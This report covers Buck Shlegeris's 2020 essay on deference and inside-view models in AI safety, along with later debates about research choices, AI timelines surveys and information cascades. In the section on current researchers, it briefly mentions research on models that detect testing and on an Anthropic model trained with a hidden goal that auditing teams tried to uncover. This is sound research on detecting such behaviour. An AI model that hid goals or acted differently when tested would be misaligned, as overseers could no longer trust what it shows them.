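# Buck Shlegeris on deference and building one's own models in AI safety

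## What did Shlegeris argue in 2020?

Deference means adopting someone's view because they hold it, without having checked their reasons. Everyone has to defer sometimes, because there are far more important questions than anyone has time to study. People in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good, debate how much deference is healthy. They often choose careers based on long arguments about unfamiliar subjects, such as AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing a catastrophe. In a May 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued, roughly, that it is fine to act on trust as long as you know which steps of the argument you are trusting.

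Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety. He spent about half his time on that research and half on recruitment and outreach. MIRI noted in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that he had just written over 12,000 words answering questions from EA Forum readers. In February 2020 he ran a workshop for people already deeply committed to EA, and he wrote the post to explain the thinking behind its schedule.

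### The vocabulary

In this debate, an inside view is a model of a question that one can argue for step by step, while an outside view is a belief that rests on what other people think. For example, someone who can argue from premises they accept to the conclusion that AI is dangerous has an inside view, while someone who believes it because several clever researchers do has an outside view. Shlegeris uses "inside-view models" in his title but does not define the term.

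Forecasters use the same words for something else, which causes a lot of confusion. The classic story is in *Beware the 'inside view'*, where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook. After about a year, he asked everyone how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

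The two-year guesses came from looking at the project itself, which forecasters call taking the inside view. Their outside view is an estimate based on the record of similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, so forecasters use the phrase as a warning. In AI safety, it usually refers to something worth having. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* page includes both meanings and notes that some people would rather drop the terms. Fox's answer was an outside view in the forecaster's sense, but he knew the other teams himself and deferred to nobody, while Kahneman was deferring to Fox, his only source for the figures.

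A person's independent impression is what they would believe if they gave no weight to the mere fact that others hold different opinions, though it can take other people's reasons into account. Their all-things-considered view is what they believe after giving weight to those opinions too. Suppose a researcher gives a project a 20% chance of working and then learns that colleagues she respects give it 60%. Unless they show her an argument she had missed, her independent impression stays at 20%, while her all-things-considered view might move to 40%.

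The EA Forum's *Independent impression* page traces the idea to a 2008 blog discussion in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, suggested the name. The definitions make the line look clearer than it is. In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson asked which side a fact falls on if he has recently looked it up in an encyclopedia.

### Sketches, proofs and "sorry"

Shlegeris begins with his own case. He came across the argument for AI safety at about fifteen and believed it straight away. As he then understood it, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be a big deal, nobody knew how to pick a good goal for it, and so it might be valuable to try to work that out. Years later he could see three assumptions in there that he had not noticed making:

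- AI will not gain power gradually. If it does, people will meet systems as capable as a few dozen humans before they meet one as capable as all of humanity, and extinction becomes less clearly a risk.
- Nothing equally drastic will happen first, such as whole brain emulation (running a scanned human brain on a computer), nanotechnology or a totalitarian state that new technology makes possible.
- Useful technical work can start before anyone knows what kind of technology will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans do.

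Shlegeris considers all three objections reasonable and thinks they all have good answers. He regrets not noticing that his argument was only like a proof sketch, which gestures at why a result should be true without taking care of every detail as a mathematical proof must. He doesn't reproach himself for having been credulous, since he was still convinced ten years later.

Shlegeris names four harms of mistaking a sketch of an argument for a proof, even when the conclusion is right. People who do this reason worse with the argument and about it, much as a student with a false sense of understanding can't apply what she has read. They repeat it in conversations without knowing whether it is relevant. They may hear a counterargument that should change their mind and not realise that it should. And when someone else finds out that they don't understand their own argument, they look arrogant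 and careless, which also reflects badly on EA. Shlegeris says he is particularly guilty of this last one. The third harm seems the most serious. Someone who has never noticed that their case for AI safety assumes sudden progress won't see that news of gradual progress is relevant to it.

His remedy comes from proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs mechanically. In one of them, Lean, a user can write the keyword "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet. Lean accepts the step for the time being and checks everything else. Shlegeris's example is a proof of C by way of A and B, and with all its steps still open it would look like this:

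```lean
theorem goal (A B C : Prop) : C := by
  have h1 : A := sorry
  have h2 : A → B := sorry
  have h3 : B → C := sorry
  exact h3 (h2 h1)
```

Lean has verified only the last line, that C follows if the three steps hold. The user then replaces each "sorry" with a proof, or with smaller steps that have "sorrys" of their own.

Shlegeris wants people to treat questions like "is it good to work on AI safety?" in the same way, by writing down the structure of the argument, breaking it into finer steps, and knowing where the "sorrys" are. One might be "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so", Bostrom being the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. After writing that down, you can keep believing exactly what you did before, but you now know what could change your mind. For instance, Bostrom might change his, or turn out to be unreliable on that point.

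The comparison with Lean is good, but it fails in two places. Mathlib's *Control flow*, a manual page for Lean's mathematics library, explains that Lean gives a warning whenever a proof uses "sorry". Lean's *Axioms*, part of the official reference, describes a command that lists every assumption a proof rests on, including those it inherits from other proofs, and nobody has a command like that for their own beliefs. The gaps in the teenage Shlegeris's argument were also unmarked, so Lean would have rejected the proof, whereas he didn't see them. Most of the effort therefore goes into finding the "sorrys", and Shlegeris says the good comes at the moment when you realise you were making an extra assumption.

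The other difference favours deference. The axiom behind "sorry" can prove anything, including false statements, so its presence is no evidence about whether the step is true. A well-informed person's word is some evidence, so a belief that rests partly on trust may still be well founded.

Shlegeris then adds that, outside mathematics, he thinks it is often better to weigh many arguments than to rely on one complete calculation, which fits a little awkwardly with the metaphor. He often changes his mind about whether a particular argument is good, while his larger beliefs shift slowly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a comment on the post, was confused by this. He pointed out that weighing many arguments is also a calculation, and that one advantage of the EA mindset is that people will change careers over a few fundamental premises. Ngo thought most AI safety researchers have, or should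 have, a few clear cruxes for being in the field (claims that would change their conclusion if they changed their minds about them). The two positions seem compatible, since one can mark the "sorrys" in each of twenty arguments as well as in one. Marking them may even be more useful with twenty arguments, because if they all rely on the same person's word, they are much weaker evidence than they appear.

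Part 1 ends with two ways of listening to a talk. You can learn the speaker's beliefs well enough to predict their answer to a new question, or you can judge each small argument on its merits and keep the ones that hold up. Shlegeris thinks people should do some of each. He also likes conversations in which both sides look for cruxes, since these still go well when the other person turns out to know more than you.

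### A worked example

On 19 January 2020, four months before the post, Shlegeris told Stanford's effective altruism club why he worked on AI safety. His website lists the talk as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. He reduced his case to five claims and gave each a probability, assuming the claims before it were true. The last column below, added for this report, marks where the "sorrys" would be for a student who came in knowing nothing about the subject.

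| Claim | Probability | What the student takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap AGI would transform a world like this one | 95% | Very little |
| AGI may well come within 50 years, before anything else as drastic | 60% | That the rival technologies and disasters are less likely to come first |
| Thinking ahead about AGI can do good | 70% | That even simplified versions of the problem remain unsolved |
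| Developers may well use good safety solutions if they have them | 70% | Shlegeris's impression of the developers he has met |
| His own research is the useful kind | 50% | All of it |

The student can check a fair amount alone. To show why price matters, Shlegeris asked the audience to imagine a machine that does an hour of human intellectual work for $500,000, which would change very little, and then one that does it for $10, which would change almost everything. A student needs no expertise to follow this. For the timing of AGI, he used Laplace's rule of succession. If people have tried something for *n* years without success, and every yearly success rate seemed equally likely at the outset, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Sixty years of failure and fifty years to come give 50/111, or 45%. Shlegeris said about 40%, so a student who did the calculation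 would get a more accurate figure than one who deferred to him. It is harder to judge whether the rule suits the question at all. Shlegeris also gave almost no argument for thinking that whole brain emulation is further away than AGI.

On thinking ahead, he asked how you would safely do good with an infinitely fast computer. Such a computer could do anything that machine learning can, so he argued that using it well should be easier than making real AI systems safe, and he didn't know how to do even the easier task. A newcomer can follow the reasoning but has to take his word that nobody else has the answer.

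From there, Shlegeris relied mostly on testimony. He thought developers would adopt a safety solution that was easy to understand and added only 10% to their costs, because people at DeepMind and OpenAI had told him they didn't want to kill everyone and he believed them. One student objected that software companies also say they care about security and then neglect it. Shlegeris agreed, and said he was much more worried about cases where safety is expensive.

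Shlegeris couldn't describe his own research because MIRI kept such work private by default. He told the students that he mostly deferred to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, when choosing technical problems. He had gone to MIRI rather than work for Paul Christiano, another leading safety researcher, partly because his skills fitted better there. Another reason was that Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano all seemed to him far smarter than he was, and two of the three were at MIRI.

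The five numbers multiply to about 14%, which he noted was somewhat lower than his real enthusiasm for the work. The list is more useful for seeing which claims a piece of news would affect. If the student later hears that MIRI's research has led nowhere, they only need to reject the last claim. The other four still multiply to 28%, and the case for some other kind of AI safety work remains. A student who had learned only that "Buck thinks this is important" would not know how much of the case to reject.

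### Trust without embarrassment

In Part 2 of the post, which is about the community, Shlegeris defended deference. He argued that it is often healthy to defer to people in EA who have thought longer and better about the important questions, or who hear private discussions among those who work on them full time. But he worried about people who *only* defer. In his view, they never practise thinking for themselves, which is the skill that gives those working full time good opinions, and they probably won't even learn which arguments the experts find persuasive. He suspected that student groups had become less sceptical since 2015.

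Shlegeris describes two cultures he would not want. In the first, people are embarrassed to ask questions or to admit that they don't follow the argument for a piece of conventional wisdom. Holes in the consensus then go unnoticed, and the newcomers who care most about careful reasoning leave because they see that members can't explain their own beliefs. In the second, people look down on anyone who believes something because they trust the person who told them, and a job carries little status unless it comes with a mandate to think about the whole picture.

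Shlegeris wants people to try to build models of whatever parts of EA interest them, but he doesn't think anyone has to have a model of everything. Someone who works in operations shouldn't feel insecure because full-time researchers understand the world better. Someone who changes their mind about one step of an argument shouldn't have to say immediately how that affects the conclusion. When people question a prestigious figure, they should try to find out how that person's beliefs fit together, instead of just collecting that person's conclusions or picking a fight.

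Shlegeris accepts deference but objects to trust that people hide, from others or from themselves. In the summary at the top of the post, he calls it unhealthy to act as if "you're a chump" for believing people you trust and respect, and asks for a culture where it's okay to act on an argument without having verified every step. Romeo Stevens, another commenter, suggested that people would risk less by joining a debate if they could say beforehand that some of their beliefs were "cached sorries". *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a post from November 2025, gives much the same advice. It ranks original work highest, deferring openly in the respectable middle, and deferring while pretending not to at the bottom.

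Shlegeris wrote that the post wasn't really insightful or well argued enough to justify how much ground it covered, but that publishing it seemed better than not doing so. He based his argument on his own history, some conversations and his impressions of student groups. He was pretty confident that these habits were healthy for him and thought it fairly likely that others would find them useful. He called it only plausible that the community would be better off for adopting them, and he ended by wishing he had better ideas for how to create such a culture.

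## Does a researcher need a personal account of why the work matters?

Shlegeris asked more of researchers than of people in operations. He wanted researchers to try thinking in end-to-end arguments, which name every step between their work and a good outcome. He once asked an AI safety researcher how their project, if it went as well as it possibly could, would make it easier to align powerful AI systems, that is, to get them to do what people want. The researcher hadn't really thought about that. Shlegeris believed this made the work less useful, but several commenters disagreed.

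### Curiosity or a plan

Jeff Kaufman objected that a lot of good research is done by people who can't explain how it will improve the world. Mathematicians, for example, often play with ideas that nobody understands well, just to see what is going on. Kaufman agreed that AI safety could go wrong if people got absorbed in interesting problems that don't help. But he suggested that the best path for the field might still be to follow curiosity, even if most projects look unpromising when researchers try to trace how they would help, and even if most really are useless. He wasn't sure of this, and said only that Shlegeris wasn't obviously right.

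Max Daniel, who had done some mathematics himself, used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He argued that someone whose main goal was to prove it would do badly if they only ever did things they could already connect to a proof. He thought this was true even of the person who would eventually succeed, except perhaps at the very end. The hypothesis was still open when he wrote, and was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. The proof alone doesn't favour either side, since the dispute is about how to choose what to work on before anyone can see how to reach a proof.

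Daniel's other example was squaring the circle. Ancient geometers wanted to know whether one could construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only ruler and compass. Some 2,000 years later, mathematicians proved that this is impossible, using a different part of mathematics. Daniel thought that if everyone working on the problem had needed an account of how their work would solve it, they might have kept thinking about rulers and compasses and never developed modern number theory.

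Shlegeris replied that he had meant something weaker, and that researchers' arguments for their work need to persuade only the researchers themselves. He often played around with ideas on a hunch, and considered that part of a good plan. He also distinguished between knowing why a problem matters and knowing how to solve it, and thought it much easier to pick unusually important problems than unusually effective methods. He asked only that people have an approach they think might be useful. That requirement is hard to object to, but it is much less demanding than requiring an argument with every step named.

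His evidence was thin: he cited Andrew Wiles, who saw that someone else's recent result might lead to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and then worked on it for seven years. Daniel answered that other mathematicians had found this strategy strange, and that it would have failed if Wiles had started as an undergraduate or lived fifty years earlier, before the necessary concepts existed. Daniel suspected that fields alternate between direct and indirect work. Early direct attempts on Fermat's theorem helped create algebraic number theory, indirect work was then probably more fruitful for a long period, and by Wiles's time a direct attempt made sense again.

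Shlegeris also cited Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, whom he considered very good AI safety researchers and who chose their directions carefully by asking which problems were important to solve. He said people without such a clear picture rarely did work he was very excited about. But someone who values end-to-end arguments will probably be more excited by work that comes with one, so his excitement isn't an independent measure of the work's quality. He said himself that he would love to see a high-quality investigation of historical examples.

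The best argument for Shlegeris's side came from his critics. Kaufman pointed out that attacking the Riemann hypothesis directly was a bad idea mainly because people had tried it for so long, and that it had been reasonable for the first people to try. Daniel agreed that this might favour attacking AI safety directly, since the field was young. Daniel had also noted that curiosity works best in fields where people know from experience which kinds of question tend to lead to useful results. If AI safety has no such rules of thumb, there may be no good alternative to working out how one's research would help.

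Daniel then imagined asking someone who works on the transparency of machine learning systems how their work helps with alignment. He and Shlegeris would both be pessimistic if the person could say only that they had seen the term on a list of research directions. Another person might show that they understood the arguments about AI risk and say that they had deliberately set the question aside, because understanding these systems would be useful in many scenarios. Daniel could be optimistic about that person's whole career, even if they were unlikely to develop their own research agenda within two years. Even someone with a complete story of how their work helps might do better to set it aside for a while. If the story depended on mathematical logic, he might tell a very junior researcher to work through a logic textbook.

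The person who has set the question aside has an argument with one large step taken on trust, which Shlegeris calls a "sorry". They know where that step is, which is most of what his post asked for, whereas the researcher in his anecdote had apparently never looked for such steps.

### Alice and Bob

A researcher could have an account of why the work matters but take it on trust from somebody else. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that this usually isn't enough for research, because research is meant to add to what people know, and that requires a detailed inside view. He took no side on whether deferring to experts is the best way to have true beliefs, but argued that research usually requires an inside view even if it is.

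In Shlegeris's example, Bob wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an expert he trusts, what would be most valuable to work on. Alice has a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and which solutions might help, but she has to summarize it in a few words, so she says "probably robustness of neural networks", roughly how reliably they behave in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve some kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind and that does nothing for alignment, because her answer depended on many considerations he has never heard of.

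Shah would have Bob first work out how a solution to robustness would reduce the risk. Suppose Bob does this and concludes that impact regularisation, which discourages an AI from having large side effects, is more valuable. If he had to bet on which of them was right, he should probably bet on Alice. But he has to decide what to work on, and Shah guesses that Bob has a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness and a 50% chance on impact regularisation. If progress on the two is worth *R* and *I*, robustness is the better choice only when

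0.01 × *R* > 0.5 × *I*, that is, when *R* > 50 × *I*.

Even if Alice is right that robustness is worth ten times as much, Bob's own choice is five times better in expectation, so he can believe her and still sensibly ignore her advice.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 1%, which is a guess. If Bob's chance with robustness were 20%, robustness would need to be worth only two and a half times as much. Alice could raise his chance by supervising him, since she could correct him whenever he misunderstood what she meant. Shah later wanted to make an exception for this case, saying that if Alice is around to mentor Bob, carrying out her agenda would probably do more good than either of the other options. Without her, Bob lacks the detail behind her advice, so a list of priorities is a poor thing to defer to compared with a supervisor who answers questions every week.

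### Acting on a view without believing it

Neel Nanda, who now runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, similarly separated belief from action. He imagines ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer's all-things-considered view should give each researcher's view 10% weight. But Nanda thinks the newcomer would get much more research done by picking one researcher at random, fully adopting their views and working on their agenda, even if only one of the ten is right.

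This is true only if focusing on one agenda produces more than splitting time among several. Suppose one of ten agendas is correct, and a year spent on it produces one unit of progress. A newcomer who picks an agenda at random has a 10% chance of producing that unit, or 0.1 units on average. Splitting the year evenly among all ten also produces 0.1 units if progress is proportional to time. But it can take months to learn an agenda well enough to contribute anything. If a tenth of a year on the correct agenda produces only 0.02 units, picking one is five times better on average. The newcomer then works from a detailed model that they got by deferring and think is probably wrong.

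A comment from 2023 took the separation further and rejected all-things-considered probabilities as a guide to action. It was a reply to the economist Philip Trammell, who had written about when people in EA should defer to one another more than to outsiders. The commenter, probably Richard Ngo, imagined having a novel plan that experts think little of, and giving their opinion the same weight as one's own:

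| | Chance of success | Payoff if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 90% | $1,000 | $900 |
| Experts' view | 10% | $100 | $10 |
| Average | 50% | $550 | $455 |

Someone who averages the chances and the payoffs separately and then multiplies them gets 50% of $550, or $275. Averaging the two expected values gives $455. The $275 is too low because the chance and the payoff are correlated, since the plan's author is either right about both or wrong about both. The commenter concluded that people should rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions.

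Trammell replied that ordinary probabilities can deal with this. If you see the corner of something sticking out of the ground, it could be a box of treasure or a huge boulder. The treasure would be easier to dig up and is also the only thing worth digging up. The value of trying is the chance that it is treasure, times the chance of getting it out if it is, times what it is worth. The same method values the novel plan at 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $100, which is $455 again. I think Trammell was right about the example. The mistake was multiplying two averages, and the correct calculation still gives the experts half the weight.

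The same mistake can also make a plan look too good. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Richard Ngo (2022) imagined one view on which you will probably get into MIT but regret going, and another on which you will almost certainly be rejected but would have loved it. Averaging the probabilities and the values separately suggests a fair chance of something fairly good, which is more hopeful than either view. If the chance of admission and the value of going are 90% and 10 points on the first view, and 10% and 100 points on the second, the expected values are 9 and 10, but multiplying the average chance (50%) by the average value (55 points) gives 27.5.

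Ngo had a better argument, close to Shah's, for relying on one's own view. Someone else's worldview may be reasonable but of little use to you, because you don't know how to apply it consistently to your own situation. He thought it was better in the long run to develop and apply one worldview that you understand very well. This doesn't justify defying experts everywhere. Another commenter gave the example of a pilot who wants to try a way of landing that 99% of pilots think is unreasonable. The gain if the pilot is right may be much smaller than the damage if the pilot is wrong. Mistakes in most research projects are less dangerous, so researchers have more room to rely on their own judgment.

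### The cost of the demand

All these arguments assume that people can form an inside view if they try. Nanda wrote in 2022 that the advice to do so had nearly driven him out of the field. He had heard that he should think for himself instead of working on something because cleverer people cared about it. He took this to mean that he had to work out, alone and before graduating, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best. Because clever people disagreed about this, he thought most of them had to be wrong and that he was supposed to do better. This belief made him anxious and put him off exploring the subject at all.

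He got out of this by trying the work. He took a year out after university and did three research internships, knowing he could go back to a career in finance. Then he joined the AI company Anthropic to work under Chris Olah, though he wasn't sure it was the best option. His views became clearer there, but he still deferred on many points.

Nanda gave four reasons for forming inside views. He found the first, that they lead to truer beliefs, mostly unconvincing, because it seemed easy to find people who were smarter and had thought about a question for longer. In a later post he predicted that a majority vote of one's five favourite alignment researchers, or even believing one of them picked at random, would beat the vast majority of inside views. He accepted that independent thinkers help a community by noticing what others miss, but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on that. He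 cared most about motivation, since it is hard to work on something you don't believe in. He ranked research quality second, because researchers make many small decisions every day and need some picture of what matters to make them well.

Shah was surprised that the later post said so little about research quality, which he considered the whole point. He could think of people without inside views who worked on projects under mentors who had them, but not of anyone who had done great independent safety research without an inside view. Nanda largely agreed that he had given this too little emphasis. He had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building, who were often under the same pressure. Shah thought these people needed only to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. He suggested testing this by asking them to describe an experiment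 that would show an AI pursuing a subgoal useful for almost any goal, in enough detail for a programmer to build it.

Nanda and Shah still disagreed about how people form inside views. Nanda said that these views form best alongside the work, and that nobody forms them by shutting themselves in a room for months. Shah said he had formed his more or less that way, although he had also read a lot and talked to other students. When Shah asked how many of the people trying to form inside views run into the problems Nanda described, Nanda guessed maybe 40%, but warned that the people who wrote to him about it weren't a fair sample.

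In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen (2022) described what it is like when neither method works. She was a data scientist in Finland with a master's degree in machine learning and helped run the national EA group. For years she avoided the question, telling herself she didn't know enough or wasn't talented enough to work on it anyway. Then she noticed that other people were deferring to her. One friend had become less worried about AI because Hyvärinen didn't seem worried. She decided that she could no longer use ignorance as an excuse, and that she needed a well-founded opinion if people were going to listen to her.

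In 2021 she set out to read until she understood. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about AIs built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse. She much preferred *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. She also took an online course on AI safety, where she looked for people who had known machine learning before they became worried. She found three, and all said that *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

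During the course, Hyvärinen realised that she had begun to talk in a mode she called "me but AI safety compatible", using the right slang and speaking of AI safety as something "we" should work on. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. The arguments she heard changed the opinions she expressed in this mode but not her real intuitions. She also realised that she was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, so she didn't really want to make up her mind.

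She is one case, and she had little contact with professional safety researchers. But she had the technical background and put in the time, so ignorance or laziness can't explain the failure. She decided she needed safer, more personal conversations, in which people who were convinced would explain their own beliefs instead of sending her a link. The pressure to have a view had made it harder for her to admit she was confused, although Shlegeris wanted people to feel free to do that.

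### Where researchers stand now

Nanda used to ask researchers why, concretely, their work would reduce the risk from AI. In September 2025 he sounded less keen on the question. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that safety people love asking "How, concretely, will this lead to good outcomes?", but that it is hard to predict the future. The argument that convinced him most was that you are probably safer if you understand a dangerous thing than if you don't. Five years earlier, Daniel had imagined a transparency researcher giving almost exactly this answer.

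Nanda then gave some concrete stories anyway. Looking inside a model might reveal whether it detects that someone is testing it, allow monitoring that takes little compute while people use it, or help explain why it did something alarming. His own career lends Kaufman some support. He started out hoping that researchers could understand nearly everything important that happens in a model, and by 2025 he thought this hadn't worked out. The research had proved useful in other ways. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and had several teams compete to find it. The winning team used a tool that came out of this kind of research.

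He still favors planning, however. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recommends starting with what it would take for AI to go well, choosing a goal such as making models believe that nobody is testing them, and then finding a measurable task to work on today. Researchers need the task because they fool themselves very easily, and they need the goal because a true finding may still be useless. This plan is looser than an end-to-end argument, but it would have given the researcher in Shlegeris's anecdote something to say.

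Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the hardest parts of alignment for about a decade, demanded much more in November 2025. He told people who want to work on those parts to assume they already defer on many important questions. He called this normal and necessary, but said it would probably keep them from contributing much, so they should find where they defer and gradually stop. He said they should be most careful with background assumptions, because people can go for years without questioning something that determines what they study. For practice, he recommends inventing complete proposals for safe AI and then working out why they fail, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. Someone who works only on components may never notice that a proposal has just moved the difficulty from one part to another.

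Benson-Tilsen said he was giving this advice without evidence, and he didn't especially recommend that anyone take up the problem. He and Nanda differ most over mentors. Nanda says access to Olah made him a far better researcher, and he made it a top priority to absorb as many of Olah's ways of thinking as he could. Benson-Tilsen wants mentors to keep their advice abstract and generally not to tell students whom to trust on a key question, because he believes nobody is close to knowing how to solve alignment. If he is right, a student who adopts a mentor's whole view of the problem will probably also adopt the mistakes that are holding the field back. Adopting a mentor's view is less risky in interpretability, where researchers can test a good part of what they learn on real models.

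## What does deference do to a community?

Shlegeris suspected from his own experience that student groups had become less sceptical. He had spent a lot of time with Stanford's EA club in 2015 and 2016, when members argued about which causes mattered most and doubted much of what EA organisations told them. The student members he talked to in 2020 seemed less independent. He attributed this largely to EA presenting itself more consistently, with longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority) clearly dominant. In 2015, EA organisations had disagreed so much that some had to be wrong, which kept reminding his friends not to take anyone's word for things. He also felt less free to tell people that donating to the Against Malaria Foundation was a terrible choice, though this was partly because he had become more worried about seeming obnoxious.

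David Moss replied in the comments that people might have been just as ready to defer in 2015 but lacked a clear consensus to defer to. He thought many of them did defer, but to different experts. Especially outside the San Francisco Bay Area, they probably trusted GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which dealt with global poverty, and saw MIRI as a crazy fringe. Moss also thought the community rewarded agreement with senior people through approval, jobs and grants, even though many of those people said they wanted more independent thinking.

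Shlegeris still thought something had changed. AI safety researchers disagreed a lot about which problems were important, so newcomers had no consensus to adopt. Yet newcomers seemed much less inclined to argue about this than his Stanford friends had been to argue about causes. This counts somewhat against Moss, but each newcomer could have been deferring to a different researcher, as Moss thought people had done in 2015.

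Neither Shlegeris nor Moss had measured deference. Shlegeris compared one club with the students he happened to meet five years later, and Moss also relied on impressions. Moss linked to survey data on which causes people favoured, but we can't tell from such data how they came to favour them. In July 2025 Noah Birnbaum commented that people at the University of Chicago had a healthy level of scepticism, but added that he might just be judging by what he was used to. If Moss is right, the students of 2015 were sceptical because their leaders disagreed in public, and praising independent thinking won't do much once the leaders agree.

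### Counting one opinion four times

The best-known danger of deference in a group is an information cascade, in which people copy one another's opinions until a few original judgments look like many. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1:4) that AGI will arrive within ten years, and an expert tells you that it will. If she is three times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, you should triple your odds to 3:4, or a 43% chance.

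Now suppose that four people tell you the same thing, but three of them got it from the fourth. You have still heard only one judgment, so you should still be at 43%. If you take them for four independent judgments, you will multiply by three four times:

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/4, which is about 95%.

Nobody has lied to you, and the expert may well be right. But you are far too confident, and it will take much more evidence than it should to change your mind.

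A cascade can also start when everyone counts correctly. For example, a hundred researchers might choose in turn between projects A and B, which seem equally good at first. Each has private evidence that points to the better project two times in three. They can see earlier researchers' choices but not their evidence, and when the overall evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own. The first two choose A. The third has evidence for B, but she can infer that the first two both had evidence for A. A is still twice as likely as B to be the better project, so she sensibly chooses it.

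She would have chosen A whatever her own evidence was, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. There is a one in nine chance that the first two were both misled, and in that case all hundred choose the wrong project. If they had pooled their evidence, the other 98 pieces would almost certainly have corrected the mistake.

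### Whom people deferred to in 2022

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) worried that something like this was happening with AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach milestones such as AGI. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who gave a date had worked it out for themselves. The rest might be treating one another's dates as independent when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. They would then be overconfident, and might think the question was pretty much settled because they kept hearing the same answer.

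One commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, traced such a chain in 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from others, and eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Gaensbauer no longer remembered the threshold, but he remembered that Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. So a cascade can spread a true belief, although the dozen people had given him no more evidence than Hassabis alone would have. Another commenter cited laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt in which cascades formed consistently. Some cascades started from misleading evidence and continued even after better evidence arrived.

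Clarke also ran an open survey, which 91 users of the EA Forum and the related forum LessWrong took. Respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Clarke (2023) reports in *Deference on AI timelines* that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the subject. Both came up at least twice as often as any of the other answers. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy.

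Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because he thought their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, so the five leading names represented fewer than five independent judgments. The result fits his worry fairly well, though he had expected less varied answers and fewer people who said they relied on their own view.

The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical even of forum users. Clarke didn't ask how much weight they gave to each person, or how much thought they required before calling a view their own. He suspected that people with inside views had been keener to answer, because it is cool to have one. A commenter suggested that the survey had measured whom people *claim* to defer to. The survey also didn't ask whom those people deferred to in turn. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named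 more often. If so, there was more deference than the survey recorded.

These answers date from just before the release of ChatGPT and are a poor guide to whom people follow now, but the complaint has lasted. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) wrote that most of the resources for reducing existential risk went to work based on the assumption that AGI would arrive in less than a decade. He thought this consensus was somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it seemed. He had no figures on who was deferring to whom, but he wished people would name the person they relied on, so that he could criticise that person's argument instead of "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

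### What else can go wrong

*Dangers of deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) lists other problems besides cascades, some of them about motivation. If you are going to defer on a question anyway, learning more about it won't change what you do, so you have little reason to look into it. When many people are in this position, fewer new facts reach the group, including the people everyone else defers to. People who defer also tend to act alike, so the group leaves worthwhile options unexplored.

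Deference can also spread beliefs that leaders don't hold. People often infer what a leader believes from what the leader does, and leaders sometimes act for the sake of appearances. Suppose the head of a safety organisation privately expects a new regulation to fail but praises it to stay on good terms with officials. The officials may not be fooled, but a follower might be, and might spend two years working on the regulation because of a belief that nobody, including the leader, had good reason to hold.

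Benson-Tilsen also thought that deference allows hype, fraud and power-grabbing, because people may give money based on an opinion they haven't examined. All of this gets worse if people follow whoever already has the most followers.

He presented these as mechanisms and didn't try to measure how common any of them is. One commenter accepted that deferring to others about what to believe has costs, but thought it also brings massive benefits in efficiency, and probably in accuracy, as long as one chooses mainstream thinkers over contrarians. Another suggested that researchers should mostly defer about what is worth investigating. When someone they trust is confident of something surprising, they can examine the same evidence and still reach their own conclusion. Benson-Tilsen liked this idea. It would preserve much of the benefit of expert advice while giving the group a new judgment, though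 only for people with time to investigate.

### When it helps to know less

If groups can agree too early, they might do better when their members know less about each other's work. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes a computer simulation in which this was sometimes true. The less connected groups were more reliable but took longer to learn.

In one telling of the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If all the doctors go back to the old drug, nobody collects more data on the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

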